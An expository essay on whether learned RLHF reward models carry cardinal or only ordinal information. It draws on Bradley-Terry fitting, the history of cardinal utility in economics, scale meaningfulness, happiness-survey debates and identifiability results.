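# Whether Learned Reward Models Have a Meaningful Scale: Ordinal Preferences, Cardinal Rewards and Claims of Diminishing Returns

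## How preference comparisons become reward numbers

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of responses, so that the responses people prefer receive higher rewards. They then use these rewards to train a language model. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is a standard stage in building chat assistants.

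Suppose a reward model gives three answers to the same prompt the scores 0, 2 and 4. The scores rank the answers, but it is less clear whether going from 0 to 2 is as large an improvement as going from 2 to 4. Equal gaps between thermometer readings mean equal differences in temperature, whereas finishing positions in a race give only the order. The claim that rewards have diminishing returns, with each further step worth less than the one before, makes sense only if the sizes of reward gaps are meaningful, as they are for temperatures. Whether they are depends on where the scores come from.

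### From choices to scores

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the basic pipeline in three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Then they generate responses with the language model, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

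*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes an early version of this process, which OpenAI used to train its InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors labelled the data, and the reward model's training set covered some 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses, and the researchers split every ranking into pairs, so four responses yielded 6 comparisons and nine yielded 36. For mathematics and code, developers now often replace the reward model with an automatic check of the answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun, treats such checks as a complement to RLHF because they do not capture qualities like helpfulness and tone.

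Liu and his co-authors take an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and 1,500 people in 75 countries. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and the user should check a recent source. The person preferred the longer answer. A reward model's training data would contain the prompt, the two answers and which one the person preferred. It would not include whether they chose it for the correct name or for the advice, or how much better it was.

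*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports early experiments that asked people for scores directly. People struggled to make consistent fine-grained distinctions when they had to give an absolute number, and in tests on synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Comparisons are noisy too. When the researchers picked the best of four short texts, they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. The InstructGPT contractors agreed on about 73% of their comparisons.

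### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from choices to numbers, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. Almost all of them use one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry model puts the chance that a person prefers response $A$ to response $B$ at

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

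The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an example of a link function. Here, a link function is an increasing function that turns a reward gap (the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt) into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 2.2 gives $1/(1+e^{-2.2})$, or about 90%. The gap can also be calculated from the probability, because it is the natural logarithm of the odds. A response that wins 90% of the time has odds of nine to one, and the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. For the three answers scored 0, 2 and 4, the model predicts that people choose the middle answer over the worst 88% of the time, the best over the middle equally often, and the best over the worst 98% of the time.

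Fitting the network means finding the settings under which the choices that people actually made are as probable as possible, a procedure statisticians call maximum likelihood. In practice the training program minimises the average of

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the response that won the comparison and $y_l$ the one that lost. If the network puts the winner 2.2 ahead, the loss is about 0.1. If it puts the winner 2.2 behind, the loss is about 2.3, and the program shifts the two scores much more strongly.

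If 100 people compare the same two answers and 90 choose $A$, the total loss is smallest when the predicted probability of choosing $A$ is 0.9, which happens at a gap of 2.2. A larger gap would make the ten choices of the other answer too improbable, and a smaller gap the ninety choices of $A$. Developers apply the same method to image generators, and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a text on those models, describes the fit as adjusting the predicted win probabilities until they match the win rates in the data.

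Real datasets almost never contain 100 judgments of the same pair. They typically contain one, as *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) points out. If each response had its own independent score, the best gap after a single comparison would be infinite, because the loss keeps falling as the winner's lead grows. Fitted gaps are finite because one network has to score every response. Liu and his co-authors show this in a simplified case where the reward is a weighted sum of features that the language model computes from the text (4,096 of them in LLaMA 7B). Fitting the weights is then ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. Pairs that differ in similar ways share the same weights, so the fit combines the judgments made about them. A fitted gap of 2.2 therefore means roughly that people choose this kind of response nine times in ten in similar comparisons,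 even if only one person judged this particular pair.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, and both responses always answer the same prompt. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt therefore changes no prediction, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, as Zhao notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). So comparisons alone give no reason to treat a 4 on one prompt as equal in quality to a 4 on another. The zero point is also arbitrary, which let OpenAI's researchers shift their reward model's scores so that the contractors' demonstration answers averaged zero.

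### From scores to a trained language model

With a reward model in hand, developers could simply train the language model to score as high as possible. The trouble is that the reward model is only an estimate, and a model that drifts far from its starting point may find responses that exploit its errors. The usual remedy is to charge the language model for drifting. The starting point is called the reference policy, "policy" being the term in reinforcement learning for a system that chooses actions, here responses. Writing $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference policy and $\pi$ for the model in training, the objective for each prompt is to maximise

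$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

that is, the average reward of the model's responses minus a penalty with weight $\beta$.

The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution of responses has moved from the reference policy's. To estimate it, one samples responses from the model in training, divides each response's probability under that model by its probability under the reference policy, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows large when the trained model often gives responses that the reference policy almost never gave. According to Lambert, most RLHF systems still used this penalty in 2026.

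The objective has an exact solution. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the quantity to be maximised into

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator does not yet sum to one over all responses, but dividing it by its total, $Z(x)$, makes it a proper probability distribution, $\pi^*$. The objective then equals $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Training cannot change $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. The best possible policy is therefore $\pi^*$ itself:

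$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

In words, training multiplies each response's original probability by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$ and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the reference policy gives the answers scored 0, 2 and 4 with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and set $\beta$ to 1. The multipliers are 1, 7.4 and 54.6, and after rescaling the probabilities are about 7%, 27% and 66%. The average reward rises from 1.0 to about 3.2, with a KL penalty of about 1.1, so the reward minus the penalty is about 2.1. A model that always gave the best answer would get a reward of 4, but its KL penalty would be the logarithm of 10, about 2.3, leaving 1.7. With $\beta$ at 2, the probabilities change less, to 28%, 38% and 34%.

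Zhao cautions that the formula is an idealisation, since nobody can list every possible response to a prompt. Training algorithms approximate the solution by generating samples and making many small updates. But the formula does describe the target of this training, and the size of a reward gap directly affects that target. If one answer's reward is 2 higher than another's, the gap multiplies the odds of the first over the second by $e^{2/\beta}$.

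A reward model can also improve responses without further training. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes $n$ responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest reward, no matter how much higher it is than the others.

### Order and gaps

A monotone transformation applies a strictly increasing function to the scores. This keeps their order but may change the relative size of the gaps between them. If three answers score 0, 2 and 4, the two gaps are equal. Taking square roots gives 0, 1.41 and 2, which makes the lower gap more than twice the upper one. Squaring the original scores gives 0, 4 and 16, which makes the upper gap three times the lower one.

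A positive affine transformation is more restricted. It multiplies every score by the same positive number $a$ and adds the same number $b$, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The gap between scores $r$ and $s$ becomes $(ar+b)-(as+b)=a(r-s)$. Every gap changes by the same factor, so equal gaps stay equal and the larger of two gaps stays larger. For example, multiplying 0, 2 and 4 by 3 and adding 10 gives 10, 16 and 22, which turns two gaps of 2 into two gaps of 6.

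The table applies the training formula to several versions of the three scores, again starting from reference probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%.

| Scores | Lower and upper gap | $\beta$ | Probabilities after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4 | 2 and 2 | 1 | 7%, 27%, 66% |
| 0, 3, 4 | 3 and 1 | 1 | 5%, 50%, 45% |
| 0, 1, 4 | 1 and 3 | 1 | 9%, 12%, 79% |
| 10, 14, 18 | 4 and 4 | 2 | 7%, 27%, 66% |

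All four versions rank the answers identically, and best-of-n sampling would select the same one under each. Yet with the scores 0, 3 and 4, the trained model gives the middle answer more often than the best one. The last row doubles the original scores and adds 10. Doubling $\beta$ as well cancels the change, so the choice of zero point and unit for the reward doesn't affect the trained model, provided that the developer adjusts the penalty to match. Ziegler and colleagues fixed both by convention, rescaling each reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's responses so that the scale stayed consistent across training.

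Training uses the sizes of the gaps between scores, and different sizes produce a different language model, yet a person comparing responses supplies only "A is better than B". Such verdicts fit the scores 0, 3 and 4 for three responses just as well as 0, 2 and 4. Some interfaces collect more than this. Lambert describes an early one that had labellers rate the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced those answers to a plain win or loss before fitting the reward model. Zhao describes a rater who prefers a cautious medical answer to a shorter one that leaves out a critical caveat. That choice does not determine how much the rater values caution or brevity.

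The sizes of the gaps between rewards come from people's inconsistency. If everyone always picked the better answer, the data would contain only an order, and the fitted gaps would grow without limit. But people sometimes pick the worse answer, presumably less often when it is much worse, so the frequency of their choices carries information that a ranking lacks. The Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic curve to convert that frequency into a distance. The curve is an assumption, and so is reading the distance as an amount of improvement. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* rejects the second assumption, arguing that how often people choose a response can badly misrepresent how much the improvement matters. Economists had a much older version of this dispute, over whether a person's utility has a size as well as an order.

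## Ordinal and cardinal utility, and what a claim of diminishing returns requires

Nineteenth-century economists treated utility, the benefit a person gets from having something, as a quantity measurable in principle. Alfred Marshall stated a law of diminishing utility in his *Principles of Economics*: as a person's stock of a thing grows at a steady rate, the benefit grows more and more slowly. A second loaf of bread adds less benefit than the first, and a third adds less than the second. The law is meaningful only if the sizes of these gains can be compared.

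### Why economists dropped diminishing marginal utility

By the 1930s many economists doubted that behaviour could reveal such sizes. Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I*, took the argument from the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. A person's utility function determines which of any two baskets of goods they prefer, but it can't be recovered from those preferences, because any numbering that gives higher numbers to preferred baskets fits them equally well. One could number successive positions on someone's scale of preference 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, or with any other rising series, and nothing the person did would favour one series over another.

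Suppose a person's utility from $x$ loaves and $y$ bottles of milk is $\sqrt{xy}$. With the milk held fixed, each extra loaf adds less than the last. Squaring the function gives $xy$, and now every loaf adds the same amount. Squaring again gives $x^2y^2$, and each loaf adds more than the one before. All three functions rank every basket identically, so no purchase could show whether the marginal utility of bread (the utility of one more loaf) falls, stays level or rises. In general, if an increasing function $F$ relabels the utility $U$, then

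$$\frac{\partial^2 F(U)}{\partial x^2}=F'(U)\,\frac{\partial^2 U}{\partial x^2}+F''(U)\left(\frac{\partial U}{\partial x}\right)^2.$$

The last term can have either sign, and it can outweigh the first.

Hicks and Allen replaced marginal utility with the marginal rate of substitution, the amount of one good that would just compensate a person for losing a unit of another. A ranking determines this rate, but not marginal utility. Someone with four loaves and four bottles who loses a loaf needs 1.33 more bottles to be as well off as before, and a further 2.67 bottles after losing a second loaf. These figures are the same for all three functions, because relabelling multiplies both marginal utilities by $F'(U)$, which cancels from their ratio. Hicks and Allen also replaced the assumption of diminishing marginal utility with the assumption that the required compensation rises with each unit lost.

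This change let Hicks and Allen ask how rapidly the rate increased, which economists had seldom dared to ask about marginal utility. Pareto had at first added a further condition, that the rate also rises when a person gets more milk without giving up any bread. Hicks and Allen thought this condition had many exceptions, although it seems to express the old principle of diminishing marginal utility equally well.

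### Lange's reply

Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, separate three claims that ordinalists tended to treat as one: that utility only represents preferences, that preferences only rank options, and that choices only reveal that ranking. A person could accept the first claim and still hold that people prefer some things more strongly than others. Oskar Lange took that position in 1934, in *The Determinateness of the Utility Function*.

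Pareto considered whether a consumer could tell which of two changes was more satisfying, going from basket $x$ to basket $w$ or from $z$ to $y$, but he thought such judgments too imprecise for science. Lange started from this passage and assumed that people could make these judgments. He argued that someone who ranks changes as well as states has a utility function fixed up to a positive affine transformation. Moscati (2013), in *How Cardinal Utility Entered Economic Analysis during the Ordinal Revolution*, traces the modern idea of cardinal utility to this discussion. He argues that the idea came out of the ordinal revolution and that popular histories are wrong to place it earlier.

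Suppose the utilities of the available options fill a continuous range. Let $F$ be any relabelling that keeps the ranking of changes, and let $b$ lie midway between $a$ and $c$. The steps from $a$ to $b$ and from $b$ to $c$ are equal and must remain equal after relabelling, so $F(b)$ lies midway between $F(a)$ and $F(c)$. Since $F$ is increasing and sends every midpoint to a midpoint, it is a straight line.

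With only a few options, the conclusion fails. If three options have utilities 0, 1 and 3, the upper step is larger than the lower, and the two together are larger than either. Utilities of 0, 1 and 10 give the same ranking of changes, but the upper step is now nine times the lower one instead of twice. Lange's sketch of a proof was unsound, and the mathematician Franz Alt supplied proper axioms in 1936.

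Roy Allen, Hicks's co-author, objected instead that nobody could express a ranking of changes through acts of choice, though he agreed that such a ranking would do what Lange wanted. He said the evidence would have to come from introspection or from questioning people. Much of the later work on cardinal utility tried to get that evidence from choices after all.

### Choices among lotteries

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took gambles as their data. Their key assumption, usually called independence, is that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, leaves a person's preference between them unchanged. Together with some more routine conditions, it implies that the person ranks lotteries by their expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Suppose someone prefers an even chance of $w$ or $z$ to an even chance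 of $x$ or $y$. Then

$$\tfrac12u(w)+\tfrac12u(z)>\tfrac12u(x)+\tfrac12u(y),$$

and moving terms across gives $u(w)-u(x)>u(y)-u(z)$. A choice between gambles has become a comparison of two gaps.

This is hard to run as an experiment because the subject has to regard the chance as even. In the 1950s, the philosopher Donald Davidson, working with Patrick Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel, found that people seemed to prefer betting on heads to tails, or on odd rolls of a die to even ones. They ended up using a die engraved with the meaningless syllables ZEJ and ZOJ. As Baccelli and Mongin recount, the researchers could then estimate utilities for small sums of money, but could not tell from the data whether people maximise expected utility.

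A deeper dispute was about what these gaps measure. Suppose a person is indifferent between £40 for certain and a coin toss for £100 or nothing. Setting $u(£0)=0$ and $u(£100)=1$ gives $u(£40)=0.5$, so the first £40 counts for as much as the next £60. Money may matter less to this person as the amount grows. Or every pound may matter equally, so that £40 has a strength of preference of 0.4, and the person may accept £40 instead of an average of £50 because they dislike gambling. The person's choices among lotteries would be the same in either case.

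Luce and Raiffa pressed this objection in 1957, and Baccelli and Mongin find it decisive. The axioms concern preferences over gambles and do not address whether one preference is stronger than another, so moving terms across an inequality cannot supply that interpretation. Quiggin (2002) reports in *Expected utility* that Maurice Allais, the most prominent critic of expected utility, wanted a cardinal utility for wealth under certainty and a separate specification of attitudes to uncertainty. In *‘Cardinal Utility’ and Risky Choice*, Bouyssou and Vansnick give necessary and sufficient conditions for utility under certainty and utility derived from lottery choices to agree up to a positive affine transformation. Those conditions are additional assumptions that a set of lottery choices cannot establish.

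In 1937 Paul Samuelson tried to measure utility from spending over time instead. He assumed that people maximise a sum of utilities from different dates, with later ones discounted. Adding across dates then fixes the scale of utility, as averaging across outcomes does for lotteries. Samuelson was uneasy with this approach. In *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, Fievet (2021) argues that he doubted people had the mental abilities it presupposed, and that his later ordinalism was already visible.

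### Rankings of differences

In 1955, Suppes and Muriel Winet returned to Lange's idea and looked for choices that would reveal how a person ranks differences in utility. In their example, a woman who owns a toaster and a floor waxer may trade the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. If she makes the first trade, the difference in utility between the waffle iron and the toaster is at least as large as that between the blender and the waxer. One could also ask how much she would pay for each exchange, but that brings in money, which was not one of the original options. This method works only if her preference for more money over less doesn't depend on which appliances she has.

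The key assumption is that her answers behave like comparisons of distances. For example, reversing two changes should reverse their order, so if going from $x$ to $w$ is the larger gain, going back from $w$ to $x$ should be the larger loss. The paper's own axioms oddly treated a gain and the corresponding loss as equal in size, and Suppes gave suitable axioms only in later work. Baccelli and Mongin nevertheless judge this the one approach that both uses genuine choices and measures strength of preference, because its axioms are about strength of preference. The approach's weakness is practical, since in 1965 Suppes and Duncan Luce knew of no experiment that had used either the trades or the payments to measure utility differences.

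### Choice frequencies

Reward models belong to the third tradition, which uses people's inconsistency. Gerard Debreu gave its central theorem in 1958, in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*. Write $P(a,b)$ for the probability that a person picks $a$ when offered $a$ or $b$. Debreu's condition, known as the quadruple condition, is that for any four alternatives

$$P(a,b)\ge P(c,d)\quad\text{if and only if}\quad P(a,c)\ge P(b,d).$$

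If probabilities rise with utility gaps, this condition must hold, because $u(a)-u(b)\ge u(c)-u(d)$ and $u(a)-u(c)\ge u(b)-u(d)$ are the same inequality rearranged. The converse also requires a rich enough set of alternatives. *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets* (Ryan, 2015) states this requirement as a solvability condition: if a person picks $a$ over $b$ at least 70% of the time and over $c$ at most 70% of the time, there is some option over which they pick $a$ exactly 70% of the time, and the same holds for every other percentage strictly between 0 and 100. Under both conditions, there is a utility function whose gaps have the same order as the choice probabilities. That function is unique up to a positive affine transformation (Davidson and Marschak, 1958, *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*). Debreu did not have to assume a logistic curve or any other particular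 link function.

The theorem assumes that a given probability corresponds to the same gap for every pair. *Time will tell* (2018) describes the usual version of this assumption, in which the error in people's judgments has the same distribution for every comparison, except that its centre shifts. If some pairs are easier to judge than others, choice frequencies reflect both the ease of comparison and the size of the improvement.

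The method also fails when a person always makes the same choice. A person will always take six cents over five, and always take thousands of dollars over nothing. Both choice probabilities are 1, so the two differences in utility would have to be equal, which Davidson and Marschak call "intuitively absurd". They therefore restricted their theory to probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, thought the difficulty went further. He described a boy who wavers between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, slightly favouring the pony, and also between the pony and a fancy bicycle, slightly favouring the fancy bicycle. Between the two bicycles, he picks the fancy one without hesitating. Suppose he makes each of the first two choices 55% of the time and the third 99% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 55% preference corresponds to a reward gap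 of about 0.2. The two gaps add up to about 0.4, so the model predicts that he picks the fancy bicycle over the ordinary one only about 60% of the time.

Savage's three options do not quite produce a contradiction, although Baccelli and Mongin treat the case as one. Davidson and Marschak proved that a suitable utility function exists for three options whenever the probabilities satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if $a$ beats $b$ and $b$ beats $c$, each at least half the time, then $a$ beats $c$ at least as often as in either of those comparisons. The boy's choices satisfy this condition, and a link function that rises very steeply, from 55% at a gap of 1 to 99% at a gap of 2, would fit them. Adding a fourth gift can create a contradiction. Suppose he picks a pony with a saddle over one without 99% of the time, but picks the saddled pony over the ordinary bicycle only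 60% of the time. Since he slightly prefers the plain pony to the ordinary bicycle, the utility gap between the saddled pony and the bicycle should be at least as large as the gap between the two ponies. No increasing link function can assign 60% to the larger gap and 99% to the smaller.

The boy, however, can easily compare the two ponies but not a pony and a bicycle. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2020), in *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery*, distinguish a person's ranking of options, the intensity of their preferences, and the ease of each comparison. The model they study, which generalises the logistic one, uses a single set of utilities to represent all three. That is a substantive assumption about people, and it does not hold for the boy.

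### Which statements survive a change of scale

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by the transformations that preserve their information. Building on this, Suppes and Joseph Zinnes proposed in 1963 that a numerical statement is meaningful if none of the transformations permitted for its scale changes whether it is true. Converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit never changes whether today is warmer than yesterday, but it can change whether today is "twice as warm", since 20°C is twice 10°C but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68°F and 50°F.

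The table applies the test to scores for a few responses. The middle column describes someone who can rank the gaps between them by size but knows nothing else about how large the gaps are.

| Statement | Only the order is fixed | The order of gaps is also fixed | Fixed up to a positive affine transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| B beats A | Meaningful | Meaningful | Meaningful |
| The first gap is larger than the second | Not meaningful | Meaningful | Meaningful |
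| The first gap is twice the second | Not meaningful | Not meaningful | Meaningful |
| One group has the higher average | Not meaningful | Not meaningful | Meaningful |
| B's score is twice A's | Not meaningful | Not meaningful | Not meaningful |

The entries about gaps follow because a positive affine transformation multiplies every gap by the same factor, while other monotone transformations do not. The test establishes only that a statement can be true or false, so a statement that passes may still be false.

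Baccelli and Mongin call utilities of this kind relatively cardinal, because they are unique only within a chosen form of representation. The Bradley-Terry model, for example, can also be written with a positive strength $s=e^r$ for each response, so that $A$ beats $B$ with probability $s_A/(s_A+s_B)$. Rewards of 0, 2 and 4 correspond to strengths of 1, 7.4 and 54.6, and both forms give the same predictions. The two gaps in reward are equal, but the upper gap in strength is more than seven times the lower. Choice frequencies alone give no reason to treat differences in reward as a better measure of improvement than differences in strength.

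### Three claims about diminishing returns

"Reward has diminishing returns" can mean at least three different things. It may mean that each further point of reward adds less to a response's true value. Suppose three responses have rewards of 0, 2 and 4 and true values of 0, 3 and 4, so that value flattens as reward rises. If an increasing transformation changes the rewards to 0, 3 and 4, value rises in a straight line. If one changes the true values to 0, 2 and 8 instead, value accelerates. The claim therefore needs a cardinal scale for reward and another for value, as well as evidence about value that doesn't come from the reward model. If the reward was supposed to measure value, a flattening curve means that the score is miscalibrated.

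People sometimes use "diminishing returns" to mean that reward itself flattens as a system optimises harder for it. This claim requires a cardinal reward and a stated measure of effort. In best-of-n sampling, if the rewards of single responses follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the expected reward of the best response is $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n$, so each extra sample adds less than the one before. But each doubling of the number of samples adds slightly more than the last: going from one sample to two adds 0.50, from two to four 0.58, and from four to eight 0.63. Replacing each reward with the share of single responses it beats keeps the order of the responses but changes the expected best score to $n/(n+1)$, so the same three doublings add 0.17, 0.13 and 0.09. Whether returns diminish therefore depends on both the scale for reward and what counts as a step of effort.

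Marshall's law is a claim of the remaining kind, in which each added unit of some physical quantity adds less value. For example, the tenth paragraph of an answer might help a reader less than the second. Length already has a unit, so the claim needs a cardinal scale only for value. The choice of step still matters, because equal additions of words are not equal percentage increases. Hicks and Allen's substitute can also be used here, and it requires only rankings. One could ask how many extra words a reader would accept in exchange for one more worked example, and whether that number falls as the answer gets longer.

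None of these claims implies another. For example, each added paragraph may benefit readers less than the one before while true value still rises in proportion to reward, because later paragraphs also increase the reward by less.

### A test case: happiness surveys

Economists have had a similar argument about happiness. Surveys ask people whether they are, for example, very happy, pretty happy or not too happy, and researchers use the answers to compare the average happiness of groups. *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang, 2019) argues that relabelling the scale can reverse almost any such comparison.

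A standard analysis of happiness surveys assumes that happiness, $h$, is normally distributed in each group and that people choose an answer according to which of several thresholds they exceed. Suppose group A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while group B has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.2, so group A looks happier. The survey answers would be the same if true happiness were $e^h$ instead of $h$, with the thresholds relabelled to match. If $h$ has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $e^h$ is $e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}$, which is 4.48 for group A and 4.57 for group B, so the ranking reverses. This happens because the transformation stretches the top of the scale, where group B has more people. If the apparently happier group had the wider spread, stretching the bottom of the scale would reverse the ranking instead.

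The ranking of two groups by average happiness stays the same under every increasing transformation of the scale only when one group has at least as large a share of people as the other above every possible level of happiness. A survey with three answer categories reveals those shares at only two thresholds. Bond and Lang examined nine prominent areas of happiness research and found that the data did not meet the conditions for ranking groups without assumptions about the distribution. They reversed the standard results with transformations they considered plausible. If a reward is only ordinal, the same condition applies to ranking two language models by average reward.

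One response was to compare medians instead of averages, as Le-Yu Chen, Ekaterina Oparina and their colleagues proposed in *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes*. An increasing transformation changes the median person's score but leaves that person in the middle. In the example above, the medians are 1 and 0.8 before the transformation and about 2.7 and 2.2 after it, so group A stays ahead. Comparing medians answers a somewhat different question, because a median doesn't depend on how miserable the unhappiest people are.

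Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik defended the averages themselves in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* They pointed out that a reversal often requires people to use the answer scale in a strongly non-linear way, and argued from earlier research that people use it roughly linearly. In German household survey data, they found reversals impossible or implausible for almost all the variables they examined. Their argument relies on a claim about how people answer, because order alone does not settle the matter. This seems a reasonable way to defend a cardinal conclusion if the evidence for that claim is good.

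Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer looked for such evidence in how long people take to answer. Someone far from a threshold should reply faster than someone close to it, so response times carry information about differences among people who give the same answer. In *Happy Times*, they confirmed this effect in an online survey and used it to test the usual assumptions about the distribution of happiness. They rejected those assumptions in some cases, but found evidence broadly consistent with the qualitative conclusions of the conventional models.

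## What comparisons identify about reward

Whether a statement about reward gaps is meaningful depends on which changes of scale are consistent with the data. A quantity is identified if unlimited data, together with stated assumptions about how people choose, would determine it uniquely. If two sets of rewards predict the same choice frequencies for every pair of responses, collecting more comparisons cannot distinguish them.

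Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to several kinds of feedback in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They studied systems that act over many steps and receive a reward at each one. A trajectory is the full record of one run, and its return is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted. For a chatbot, a complete response corresponds to a trajectory and the reward model's score to its return.

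### Comparisons without noise

If people always choose the response with the higher reward, even unlimited comparisons determine only the order of the responses. Asking a thousand people about a pair gives no more information than asking one, because they all give the same answer.

Noiseless comparisons can reveal more when people compare pieces of behaviour whose rewards add up. For example, a preference between a two-step fragment of a trajectory and a one-step fragment compares the sum of two rewards with a single reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that how much this reveals depends on the environment. In some environments, comparing fragments determines the reward of every possible step, up to the choice of unit. In others, it determines only the order of the rewards and which of them are positive, zero or negative. People judge a chatbot's response as a whole, so their comparisons don't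 involve such sums.

Skalse and colleagues show that if people maximise expected return, their choices between lotteries over trajectories determine the returns up to a positive affine transformation, just as choices between gambles determine utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. Let A, B and C be three responses, from worst to best. If such a person is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that gives C with probability 2/3 and A otherwise, the gap in return between A and B is exactly twice the gap between B and C.

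Labellers don't normally choose between lotteries over answers, but some proposed methods ask for something similar. In *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025), a judge compares a batch of behaviour from the current system with a batch from a slightly altered version, and is more likely to pick a batch the higher its average reward. The algorithm takes a majority vote of many such choices and moves the system towards the alteration or away from it. It uses only the winner of the vote, so its designers don't need to know the link function. But to compare averages, the judge must already weigh large gaps in reward against small ones. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not do this accurately for large batches.

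### Why noise reveals more

Now suppose people sometimes choose the worse response. Skalse and colleagues model this with Boltzmann noise, in which the odds of choosing a trajectory with return $G_1$ over one with return $G_2$ are $e^{c(G_1-G_2)}$ for some known constant $c$. This is the Bradley-Terry model with the unit of reward fixed in advance. If people compare fragments, their choice frequencies determine the reward of every step that can occur. If they compare only complete trajectories, the frequencies determine all the returns up to one added constant. Noisy comparisons therefore provide more information than noiseless ones, which never determine the unit and may determine only the order.

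To see why errors help, let $\varepsilon$ be the difference between the errors in someone's judgments of two responses. The person chooses B over A when

$$r(B)-r(A)>\varepsilon.$$

Without noise, $\varepsilon$ is always zero, and each choice shows only whether the gap is positive. Noise makes $\varepsilon$ vary between judgments, so repeated judgments compare the gap with many different thresholds. The share of judgments that favor B is the share of thresholds below the gap. With many judgments and a known distribution of thresholds, this share gives a good estimate of the size of the gap.

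Labelling errors don't always reveal how much better one answer is than another. Suppose a labeller always knows which answer is better but presses the wrong key one time in ten. The better answer then wins 90% of the time in every pair, however large the gap, so the win rates show which answer is better but not by how much. Skalse and colleagues warn that their result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise, and that many other kinds would not reveal cardinal information. But many other kinds do reveal it, including some whose exact form is unknown.

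### A known link function

Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, writes the general model as

$$P(B\succ A)=F\big(r(B)-r(A)\big),$$

where $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of a random variable that is symmetric around zero. A logistic $F$ gives the Bradley-Terry model. A normal $F$ gives the probit model, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. Anyone who knows $F$ can run it backwards, so a choice frequency strictly between 0 and 1 fixes a gap exactly. The spread of the noise provides the unit.

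Suppose people choose B over A 90% of the time and C over B 75% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap from A to B is ln 9, or about 2.20. That is exactly twice the gap from B to C, which is ln 3, or about 1.10.

The frequencies do not determine the zero point. Cattelan notes that two people can make all the same choices even if one likes every item and the other dislikes every item. Likewise, if two studies compare different sets of drinks, their results can go on one scale only if at least one drink appears in both. Prompts are like separate studies when people compare only answers to the same prompt, so a different constant can be added to the rewards for each prompt without changing the predicted frequencies. Skalse and his colleagues have a single constant because their judges can compare trajectories with different starting points. Asking people to compare answers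 to different prompts could have the same effect.

The Bradley-Terry model also requires choice frequencies to be consistent across comparisons. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that a set of frequencies fits the model if and only if each response can be assigned a positive number so that the odds in every comparison equal the ratio of the two responses' numbers. Odds therefore multiply along a chain of comparisons. If the odds are 9 to 1 for B over A and 3 to 1 for C over B, they must be 27 to 1 for C over A, a frequency of 96.4%.

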